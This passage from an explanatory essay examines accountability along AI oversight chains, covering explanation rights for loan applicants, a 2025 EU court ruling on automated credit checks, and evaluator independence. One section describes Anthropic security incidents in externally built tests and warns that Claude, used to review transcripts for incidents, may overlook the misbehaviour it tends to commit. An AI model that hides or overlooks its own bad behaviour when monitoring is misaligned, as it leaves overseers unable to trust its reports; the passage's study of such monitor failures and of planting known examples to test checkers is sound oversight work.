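An applicant who receives an explanation under Article 86 cannot tell whether it accurately describes how the model works. If the explanation comes from the provider's software, the bank may not know either. The applicant can still check the facts in it, such as the income figure, and use it to decide whether to complain. A short explanation that reveals a wrong input may be more useful for that decision than a complete account of the model.

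The EU's highest court has dealt with a similar problem under data protection law. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must submit them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The customer then relies on an intermediary that the company does not pay and cannot dismiss.

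### What can go wrong between the developer and the user

Evaluators usually depend on the developer for what they see. Amodei compared evaluators who work inside AI companies with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Evaluators also have a reason to be polite if they expect to need access again next year. METR's published criticisms suggest that this has not silenced it, but they do not show what a more independent body would have written. The bank in the loan example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it relies on the company that wants to renew the contract to tell it how accurate the model is.

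People along the chain can also share a blind spot. All four of Anthropic's security incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Any other developer that used those tests could have had the same problem. Anthropic also used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, more than any team of people could have read, for signs of further incidents involving Claude models, and its risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. But a model that tends to overlook a certain kind of bad behaviour may do so both when it acts and when it checks. The company can test for this by hiding known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the checker finds.

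Responsibility can also get lost. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses an applicant. The loan officer followed the score, the bank followed the provider's instructions, the provider relied on tests by the company that built the language model, and an outside reviewer had clearly stated that its review was light. Each may have acted reasonably, but the applicant still has nobody to hold responsible for the mistake.

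People can instead all blame the person nearest to the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A loan officer who must formally oversee the model but has only three minutes for each application could easily become one. The investigators of the *Royal Majesty* grounding avoided this by considering the design of the officers' equipment as well as their conduct.
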